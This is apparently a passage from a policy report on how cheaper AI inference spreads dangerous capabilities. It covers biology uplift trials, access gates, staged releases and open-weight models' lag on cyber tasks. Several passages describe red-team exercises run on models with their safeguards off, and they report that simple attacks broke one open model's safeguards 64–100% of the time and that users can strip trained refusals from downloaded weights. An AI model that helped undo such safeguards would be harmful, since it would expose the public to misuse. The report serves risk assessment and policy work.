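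Large investors should therefore usually be the first to encounter new dangers. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before poorer groups catch up. A developer can use this time to warn governments and build defenses with its better model, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them.

This head start has limits. Developers don't always notice what their models can do, so a dangerous capability may be discovered only after the public has access to it. Some specialized models also need little computing. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. And a better model doesn't guarantee a defense. In biology, even a very capable model might not find a treatment for a harmful agent designed with a weaker one.

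The leader may also run out of room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so latecomers could catch up. If a dangerous capability had a similar ceiling, defenders would eventually lose the advantage of a better model, although a large company could still run many more copies of the same model.

### When someone else has paid for the training

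The example holds each actor's budget constant, but large developers have been raising theirs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the large developer's budget grew at that rate, the developer would reach a capability a hundred times as demanding as the first in 3.4 years instead of six, while the company would still need ten. Leading developers also keep many of their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, which probably widens the gap.

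But the example also assumes that actors can use only models they train themselves. Without that assumption, the head start can disappear. If a developer publishes its model's parameters in year two, an individual with $10,000 can immediately afford 20 runs at $500 each, instead of waiting until year twelve. Others can buy access from the developer or steal the parameters. Using downloadable models is already common. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of token traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

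Once a model exists, the length of the head start therefore depends on when outsiders can get access to it and afford enough inference. Falling training costs still matter because they let more groups build a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. For most individuals, though, a lower cost per success is now what widens access.

The performance effect also continues after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how users can get better results from an existing model by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer, which sometimes costs about as much as a small training run. Two actors with the same downloaded model can therefore have quite different capabilities if one has a much larger budget.

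For this reason, open-weight models may do less to equalize access than they seem to. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a rapid increase in the inference used by deployed models would make open weights less important, along with the protection of closed models against theft. A free download is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it. But when costs fall five- to tenfold a year, any given capability is too expensive only for a while. Developers can also build capabilities into small models that run on consumer hardware, and *Beyond Training* points out that controls on cloud providers don't cover these.

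Publishing a model helps some groups much more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer's decision about whether to release a dangerous model it already has. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, may be able to steal the model, copy its behavior or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders have fewer ways to do this, and opportunistic attackers have almost none. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). On average, release therefore adds that fraction of the capability's full value to what the group would have had anyway.

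Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These values are illustrative, not measured. After two years, release would add about 15% of the capability's value for sophisticated adversaries, 25% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunists. Cheap public access therefore matters most for people who would otherwise have had no access.

The same model gives a rough test of whether a head start is long enough. Suppose trusted defenders receive the model first and the public receives it τ years later. The defenders benefit fully only if they put protection in place before the public release and before an adversary finds a substitute. If they complete the work at a yearly rate μ, the chance of this is

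μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a one-year wait and the adversaries' rate of 0.95, the chance is 44% if defenders need a year on average and 80% if they need three months. A developer gains little from discovering a danger early if hospitals, software maintainers or governments take years to act on the warning.

### Who wants the capability at its new price?

Many actors who can afford a capability have no use for it, so Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) compares what a capability is worth to an actor with what it costs to acquire. An actor who values it at $1 million will have a reason to acquire it long before one who values it at $500 as the cost falls. The lower the cost, the more actors have a reason to acquire the capability, even if nobody values it more than before.

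A control regime tolerates some of this demand, perhaps from approved laboratories, and tries to stop the rest. Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions are probably these, although the list is an inference from the steps of the framework:

- Falling costs keep enlarging the group that has a reason to acquire the capability.
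- The group's demand outgrows the access that the regime is willing to tolerate.
- The work of enforcement grows beyond what the regime can sustain.

On this reading, governments have most influence over how much access they tolerate and how they enforce that limit. They can slow the fall in cost but probably can't stop it. As the cost falls, more people have a reason to get around the rules, so a regime can weaken even if its rules stay the same.

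The method of enforcement matters more as the number of actors grows. Suppose investigating each actor costs $10,000. Investigating a hundred actors would then cost $1 million, and investigating 100,000 would cost $1 billion. An automated check that costs $5 million to set up and $10 per actor would be more expensive than investigating a hundred actors individually, but it would handle 100,000 for $6 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Sytsma recommends methods whose cost rises slowly with the number of actors.

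Export controls and rules on cloud access make the capability more expensive to acquire. They deter only actors who considered it barely worth the cost. A rule that doubles the cost won't deter someone who values the capability at ten times its price. If the underlying cost falls fivefold a year, that decline also cancels out the doubling in about five months. Sytsma therefore treats these tools as a way to gain time to control whatever else an actor needs to turn the capability into harm.

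### How many more actors can pay?

The number of actors who gain access when a task gets cheaper depends on how steeply the number who can afford it falls as its cost rises. In a simple model, the number of actors who can spend at least c dollars is proportional to c^(−α). A tenfold cost cut then multiplies the number of actors by 10^α, which is 10 when α is 1 and about 32 when α is 1.5. A larger α means large budgets are rarer relative to small ones, so the same cost cut brings in more actors.

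Lower costs stop multiplying the number of actors once nearly everyone can pay. The table below uses invented numbers for a population of 1 million potential users, of whom 1,000 can spend $1 million.

| Cost of the capability | Actors who can pay, α = 1 | Actors who can pay, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | About 32,000 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
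| $1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| $100 | 1 million | 1 million |

With α at 1.5, a fall in cost from $100,000 to $10,000 adds about 968,000 actors, and a further fall to $1,000 adds none. Forecasts that multiply the number of actors by a fixed factor every year will eventually exceed the number of people who could become actors.

The cost in this calculation has to include everything the actor must buy. In the earlier $100,000 example, a tenfold fall in the price of inference lowered the total only to $82,000. That would raise the number of actors who can pay by about 22% when α is 1 and 35% when α is 1.5. A tenfold or thirtyfold increase is realistic only for work that consists almost entirely of inference, which may be true of some cyberattacks.

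Most actors who can afford an attempt can barely afford it. When α is 1, 90% of those who can afford one attempt can't afford ten, and when α is 1.5, 97% can't. If success usually takes many attempts, the newcomers may have to stop after one or two.

Real budgets may not follow this formula. People can pool their money, borrow or steal, and a group that cares about a goal may spend a much larger share of its wealth on it than another group with the same income. It would also be hard to measure α for people planning an attack, because they have good reason to hide their budgets.

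### More attempts for the same money

Cheaper inference also helps people who could already pay, because they can try more often. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an actor has $1,000 and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. At $100 an attempt, the actor can make 10 attempts and has about a 10% chance of at least one success. At $10 an attempt, the actor can make 100 attempts and the chance rises to about 63%, even though the model's ability and the actor's budget and skill haven't changed.

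The 63% figure is too high if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason. For example, the model may lack a fact that the task requires, and repeated attempts won't supply it. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the model can do the task at all, and that if it can, each attempt works 10% of the time. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but 10 attempts now give a 6.5% chance, and 100 attempts give just under 10%. Even free and unlimited attempts could not raise the chance above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model can't do the task.

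But an actor who finds out why an attempt failed may have more than a 1% chance on later ones. Failures are often informative in programming, where an error message may point to the faulty line. Learning is harder when the actor can tell only that the attempt failed.

The actor also has to recognize a success. Suppose that each answer again needs a $200 laboratory test. At the old inference price, an attempt costs $300, so $1,000 pays for three attempts and gives a 3% chance of success. At the new price, an attempt costs $210, so the same budget pays for four and gives a 3.9% chance. Free inference would allow five attempts and a 4.9% chance. With testing included, the tenfold price cut raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, compared with a rise from 10% to 63% when only inference is counted.

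Experiments also take time, and they can attract attention that private computing may not. If each experiment had a 2% chance of alerting someone, an actor who ran a hundred would face an 87% chance of at least one alert.

The simple calculation therefore fits some cyberattacks much better than it fits biology. An attacker who has a copy of a program can often test an attack on it within seconds, at almost no cost and without touching the victim's computer. Even then, 63% would be too high if the program had no flaw the model could find.

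### Would the newcomers try to do harm?

The number of attempted attacks depends on how many actors are able to attempt one and what share of them would choose to. To simplify the arithmetic, the early example kept that share constant at one would-be attacker per million people as the pool grew. There are reasons to expect the share to fall as the pool grows, and other reasons to expect it to rise.

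The share of actors who would attempt an attack could fall as the pool grows. In Sytsma's framework, the actors who value a capability most acquire it first, so lower prices add actors who value it less. Suppose 10,000 actors can afford the capability at first, and 10 of them would attempt an attack. The price then falls and 90,000 more can afford it, but only one in 10,000 of these would attempt an attack. The pool grows tenfold, while attempts rise only from 10 to 19.

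The share of actors who attempt an attack could rise as access spreads, because the first owners are mostly governments and large companies, which have reputations and assets to lose. Pilz and colleagues observe that individuals and small groups have a broader range of interests than commercial developers, so they may use the capabilities for quite different purposes. If one newcomer in 500 attempted an attack instead of one in 10,000, the total number of actors attempting one would rise to 190, 19 times as many.

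A low price can also create the intention. This is easiest to see in crime for profit, where a fraud that brings in $200 is worth committing if it costs $100 but not if it costs $1,000. Commey likewise assumes that the number of opportunistic attackers grows as public access gets cheaper. In cybercrime, plenty of people already have the intent. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, describes criminals as rapidly adopting AI. It cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw and had very probably used AI to develop an exploit for it.

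For someone who wants to kill large numbers of people rather than make money, a lower price may remove an obstacle without changing the motive. States decide differently. *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies* (Arquilla and Davis, 1993) models national leaders who consider the most likely, best and worst outcomes of seeking weapons of mass destruction. If the worst outcome is war or ruinous sanctions, saving money on AI does little to change the decision.

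The risk of discovery may matter more to a state than the price. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that help a country hide a nuclear program and technologies that help others detect it. Covert acquisition becomes more likely if concealment improves faster than detection. An actor that already had the money and the motive might then decide to try, so the share of actors with active intent can change even when the price doesn't.

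Attackers become harder to find as their share of the pool falls. Suppose a gate wrongly flags 1% of harmless users. In the original pool of 10,000 actors, it would flag about 100 harmless people and at most 10 attackers. In the pool of 100,000 with 19 attackers, it would flag about 1,000 harmless people, and investigators would have to clear roughly 50 of them for every attacker they found.

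## Is money what keeps people from hazardous biological work?

Money does not seem to be the main barrier, judging by the best-documented programs. The Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both had plenty of money for biological weapons but struggled with practical skill, organization and testing. If people mainly lack skill, cheaper inference saves them money without bringing them much closer to a weapon. But AI also gives advice, and several trials have measured how well that advice makes up for a lack of skill. It helped novices a great deal on written tasks, but much less in the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025.

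### Programs that had the money

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Its earlier biological program is less well known because it failed. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. The head of the biological program had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 and 1993 the cult released material it had made, apparently without harming anyone.

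To study how the cult developed its weapons, the team behind Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) interviewed former members. At the study's launch, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked that feel. Danzig thought chemistry was more forgiving, because someone with the right training can follow a recipe. Aum's two main sarin attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

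Organization was a problem too. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's founder, and they shelved the weapons work several times because they feared the police. The cult also went ahead with one release even though its own tests had shown no effect.

Bleek warns against generalizing from a group as strange as Aum, and he thinks its failures had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the work. A competent adviser might have caught some of the mistakes, and an AI model can give competent advice. Aum's failures are therefore good evidence that money can't replace skill, but weaker evidence that advice can't replace it.

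State programs had far more money and more experts. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that developing bioweapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however large the investment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which still needed five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three years of further experiments.

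The Soviet factory had written instructions, trained staff and a state budget, so it must have lacked something else. The comparison with a small group isn't exact, though. A state wants a weapon its army can store and rely on, and a group with lower standards might need less. But a small group would also have far fewer people to learn from and would have to hide, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues makes learning harder.

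### Which skills could an AI supply?

The Soviet factory lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris distinguish several forms of it in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, using a classification that goes back to the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is something an expert could write down but hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as handling very small amounts of liquid accurately, which experienced members of one amateur group said had taken them weeks to learn. Collective tacit knowledge develops when experts from different fields work as a team, and no single member has all of it.

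In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Jefferson and her coauthors recount that the political scientist Kathleen Vogel interviewed the researchers and learned that one of the hardest steps depended on craft-like technique. The published method did not indicate that the step was difficult. A reader with the paper and enough money for the DNA would still have needed that technique.

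In 2014, Jefferson and her coauthors used such cases to challenge the claim that cheaper DNA synthesis would make biological weapons easy to build. One of their supporting points, that the price of synthetic genes had stagnated at around $0.30 per base pair, became outdated soon afterward with the steep fall described earlier. Their main point still holds, because cheap DNA is not a working organism.

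AI might weaken the skill barrier in a way that cheap DNA could not. A model trained on a large part of the scientific literature and many forum posts about failed experiments could plausibly supply much of the weak tacit knowledge. It might also replace some collective knowledge, because it can combine several disciplines in one answer. It can't supply somatic skill in the same way, because the user still has to practice the movements it describes.

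Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes master difficult practical work, but that work was chemical, and Danzig's comparison suggests that success in chemistry is a poor guide to success in biology.

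Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply to arguments like this is that a user without basic training can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong. She adds that even correct instructions have to be adapted to local equipment and conditions, which takes skill that the instructions don't teach. Vogel argues more broadly that assessments of biological threats focus mostly on the AI itself and pay too little attention to how people and machines work together.

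### Novices do much better on paper

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. People with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

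Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives 1.175, which is a 54% chance of success, and the ends of the interval would correspond to chances of 41% and 66%. In this invented case, AI would have made success 2.7 times as likely, which is still a large improvement.

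In the institute's long-form tests of AI models, a protocol counts as "feasible" if it scores at least five out of ten, because a lower score indicates that something essential is missing. To check the scores, the institute's researchers carried out some of the AI-written protocols in a laboratory. This shows that a capable person can make at least some of the protocols work, but not that the novices could have.

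Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested a wider range of computer-based work. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, used eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding and longer design tasks. Most of them did just one task, either with AI or without it. Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

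With AI, the novices' odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so they still got most questions wrong. They did better with AI on seven of the eight problem sets. On the exception, a virology design task, the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. For that task, the researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

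Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two groups could be compared. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. The experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the result overstates how close the novices came to expertise.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The novices had probably overruled good advice or failed to ask for it. They also had trouble judging their own work. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45%. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about novices who can't check what a model tells them, and in a laboratory a wrong answer can waste weeks.

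### What happened in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial so far. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

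The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the model. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, too few for the difference to be meaningful by itself.

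AI may have helped with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled results that AI would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

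The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is still informative about money. Every participant had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and hourly pay, and the AI group had free access to the best models on the market with their safety filters off. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. The heaviest AI user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $70 even at $50 per million, the highest output price in the October 2026 list quoted earlier. A tenfold price cut would save $63. An agent working on its own would use far more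 tokens, but inference was already cheap for someone who only wants advice at the bench.

However, five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, so the skill barrier is not absolute. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge seems to be a stronger barrier to some kinds of work than to others, and experts don't always predict correctly which ones.

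The tasks were also easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous process, and some of the tasks were simplified. The success rate under these conditions was about 6%. Someone working alone in a garage would probably do worse, but this result isn't enough to estimate how much worse.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

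AI multiplied the novices' odds of success on written tasks by more than four, but it made no clear difference in the laboratory. This may be partly because experts write most biology tests, using technical language that already identifies the problem. A novice may not know what has gone wrong or which details to mention. Everyday laboratory results are also messier than exam questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which in November 2026 introduced a test based on 100 routine laboratory tasks, mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

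Some of the skill is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users lost some confidence in the models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

But a newer analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), suggests that the models were part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. The task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection. This step happens entirely on a computer, so poor manual skills couldn't explain a failure.

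In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original analysis.

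If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may have been more careful or more able in general, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, better advice could plausibly have had a noticeable effect even if the participants' manual skills had not improved.

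Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last part of it. Its result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a frontier model today. On the practical virology test, where assisted novices scored 28% in Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57% by itself, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for that model. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model.)

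The UK AI Security Institute's internal studies are more worrying. Novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier use did not predict success on the cell task. The institute's finding may partly reflect persistence, since someone who keeps working on an experiment also keeps asking the model questions.

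### What developers found in 2026

Developers test newer models than outside researchers do, but with far fewer people. In a trial described in the same summary, people used Claude models to write virology protocols, and nobody produced a complete one. Those using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes each, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, so newer models didn't always do better.

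In an exercise Anthropic reported in June 2026, five teams used a version of Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards to draw up plans on paper for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, a specialist in operations and an experienced AI user. The teams themselves rated the model's help as moderate to high for most stages, but lowest for acquiring materials and for production. Every plan had at least one critical gap.

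A second exercise is better evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But the generalists were trained biologists, and nobody tested their strategies on plants.

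The company also ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The model helped significantly, though three people are a very small comparison group. Participants and expert testers complained that the model stated its numbers with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or invented them. They could tell which only by recalculating the numbers, which a novice may be unable to do. Its instructions for larger-scale production still required trained chemists.

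Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it was not fully confident that the model could. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. MCNAIR, reviewing the same kind of judgment for the later Mythos 5.1, pointed out that most of it rested on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Exercises that small can reveal a striking ability but can't reliably show that a danger is absent.

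Choosing what to do next is still hard for models too. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to make a decision. The best two agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for the right next step. When given a one-sentence hint, the model often showed that it had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist might supply that hint without thinking about it, but a novice wouldn't know that the model needed one.

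### What cheap inference lowers, and what it leaves

AI lowers part of the barrier by helping people find information, plan, write instructions and analyze results. Results were consistent on this across the paper-based trials, and newer models are better at these tasks. Falling prices extend this help to more people. They matter most for agents that carry out long analyses, since simple advice already costs very little.

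The rest of the barrier is practical skill, materials, a suitable place to work and tests that show whether the product works. The price of a token doesn't directly affect any of these. Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

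The chances of getting past each part of the barrier multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 20% chance of getting the plan right and a 10% chance of carrying out a correct plan. The novice's chance of success is then 2%. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan to 80%, the chance of success rises to 8%, and even perfect advice could not raise it above 10%. A trained technician might carry out a correct plan 80% of the time, so the same improvement in planning would raise the technician's chance of success from 16% to 64%. AI may therefore add the most danger among people who already have some laboratory training, a far smaller group than those with access to a chatbot.

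Money still matters for someone who has no laboratory. The Active Site participants didn't have to pay for one, and the Soviet factory wasn't short of money. A person without a provided laboratory or ample funding would have to pay for facilities as well as overcome a lack of skill, and inference would be a small part of the total cost.

### Could money buy the hands?

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, with robots doing much of the physical work. If such a service could carry out any plan it received, customers could buy hands-on laboratory skill, and its price might start to fall. Hong and colleagues say their results may not apply to AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

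For some standard work, this has already happened. In two projects described earlier, Ginkgo's robots tested mixtures that GPT-5 had designed, and outside companies made and tested proteins that Claude had designed. Neither project required the AI's user to learn to handle liquids.

Ginkgo still needed its own skilled staff, however. The robots replaced repetitive handwork, in which thousands of similar reactions can use the same instructions. They would save less on a project where every step is different and each result changes the plan. Jefferson and her coauthors report that synthetic biologists expected standardization to have a similar effect, reducing the need for craft skill in some steps but requiring new skills in others. They compared it to aircraft, which manufacturers build from well-understood parts but members of the public still can't build.

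Testing would also still be difficult with robots. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A robot can run more tests at once, but it can't make living things grow much faster. Someone still has to decide whether an unclear result means the idea was wrong or the experiment failed, and AI agents did poorly at this kind of judgment in LabBench.

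In the invented example, if a service did the lab work instead of the novice and carried out a correct plan 80% of the time, the chance of success would rise from 8% to 64%. The improvement would be much smaller for unusual work that the service couldn't do reliably. It would also depend on the company accepting the job. A cloud laboratory's customer has to tell the company what to do, and the company can ask why or refuse, whereas a novice working alone doesn't need permission. Buying robots would avoid that check, but the owner would need the money to buy them and the skill to set them up and maintain them.

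## How long does restricting access to AI models hold?

A cloud laboratory can keep turning away suspicious customers for as long as it owns the robots. A company that sells access to an AI model can turn them away too, but this matters less once another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight models currently take roughly three to ten months to catch up, depending on the test. The best measurements concern cyberattacks, and the delay may be different in biology.

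### Gates on the developer's own servers

The simplest restriction is to require an account. A user has to register, usually has to pay, and may have to prove who they are, so the company can ban them or help the police find them. This mainly deters people who worry about leaving a record, since someone with a clean history can pass the check. Checking costs the company little, though honest users give up some privacy. Companies that rent out computing can do the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for them to verify who owns a customer's business and what the computing is for. A 2023 US executive order imposed identity checks on foreign customers, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

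Other restrictions depend on what the user asks for. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters on their servers to check questions and answers. Both work best against people who ask openly for something harmful. Both also hinder honest users more than identity checks do, because much legitimate research resembles hazardous work. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight AI research problems in TasteVal.

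The strength of these safeguards varies a lot between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested simple attacks on the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacks worked 64% to 100% of the time, but never against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results when it tested the previous version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested.

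Filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model comes without them. The model still has its trained refusals, but people who have its parameters can often undo them.

Vetted access is meant to keep strict filters from getting in the way of professionals' work. The developer checks a person's employer and purpose, then gives them a less restricted model. Outside evaluators already have this kind of access in biology. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 with the biological filter off, and the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Government testers have had similar access to US models for cyber work.

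Vetting excludes anyone who can't show a good reason for access. That includes most would-be attackers, but also students, small companies and researchers whose institutions the developer doesn't know. Someone has to check each applicant, so the cost grows with the number of applicants, and Sytsma warns against this kind of enforcement. An approved user may also turn out to be dangerous. Once an equally good model is free to download, vetting no longer restricts access to the capability, although professionals may still apply for access to a newer model.

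In a staged release, vetted users get the model first and the public gets it later or never. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, the public could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable.

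The defenders' head start was therefore about five months. How much that helped depends on how quickly they could fix what they found. If defenders fix flaws at a steady rate and take three months on average, they would fix about 81% of them in five months (1 − e^(−5/3)). If they take a year on average, they would fix about 34%. A staged release also keeps honest users, including defenders who didn't get into the program, from using the model during those months.

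### What the same cyberattack costs on an open model

The best measurement of cost and access together comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, which people can use only through their developers.

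The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. A technical person with little security experience could do some of them, while others would normally require a security expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

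The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. From both tests, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

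The open models were also cheaper. The table pairs each open model with the closed model it matched on the short tasks. The last column covers only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

| Closed and open model | Gap between releases | Cost of a long run | Cost of a short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

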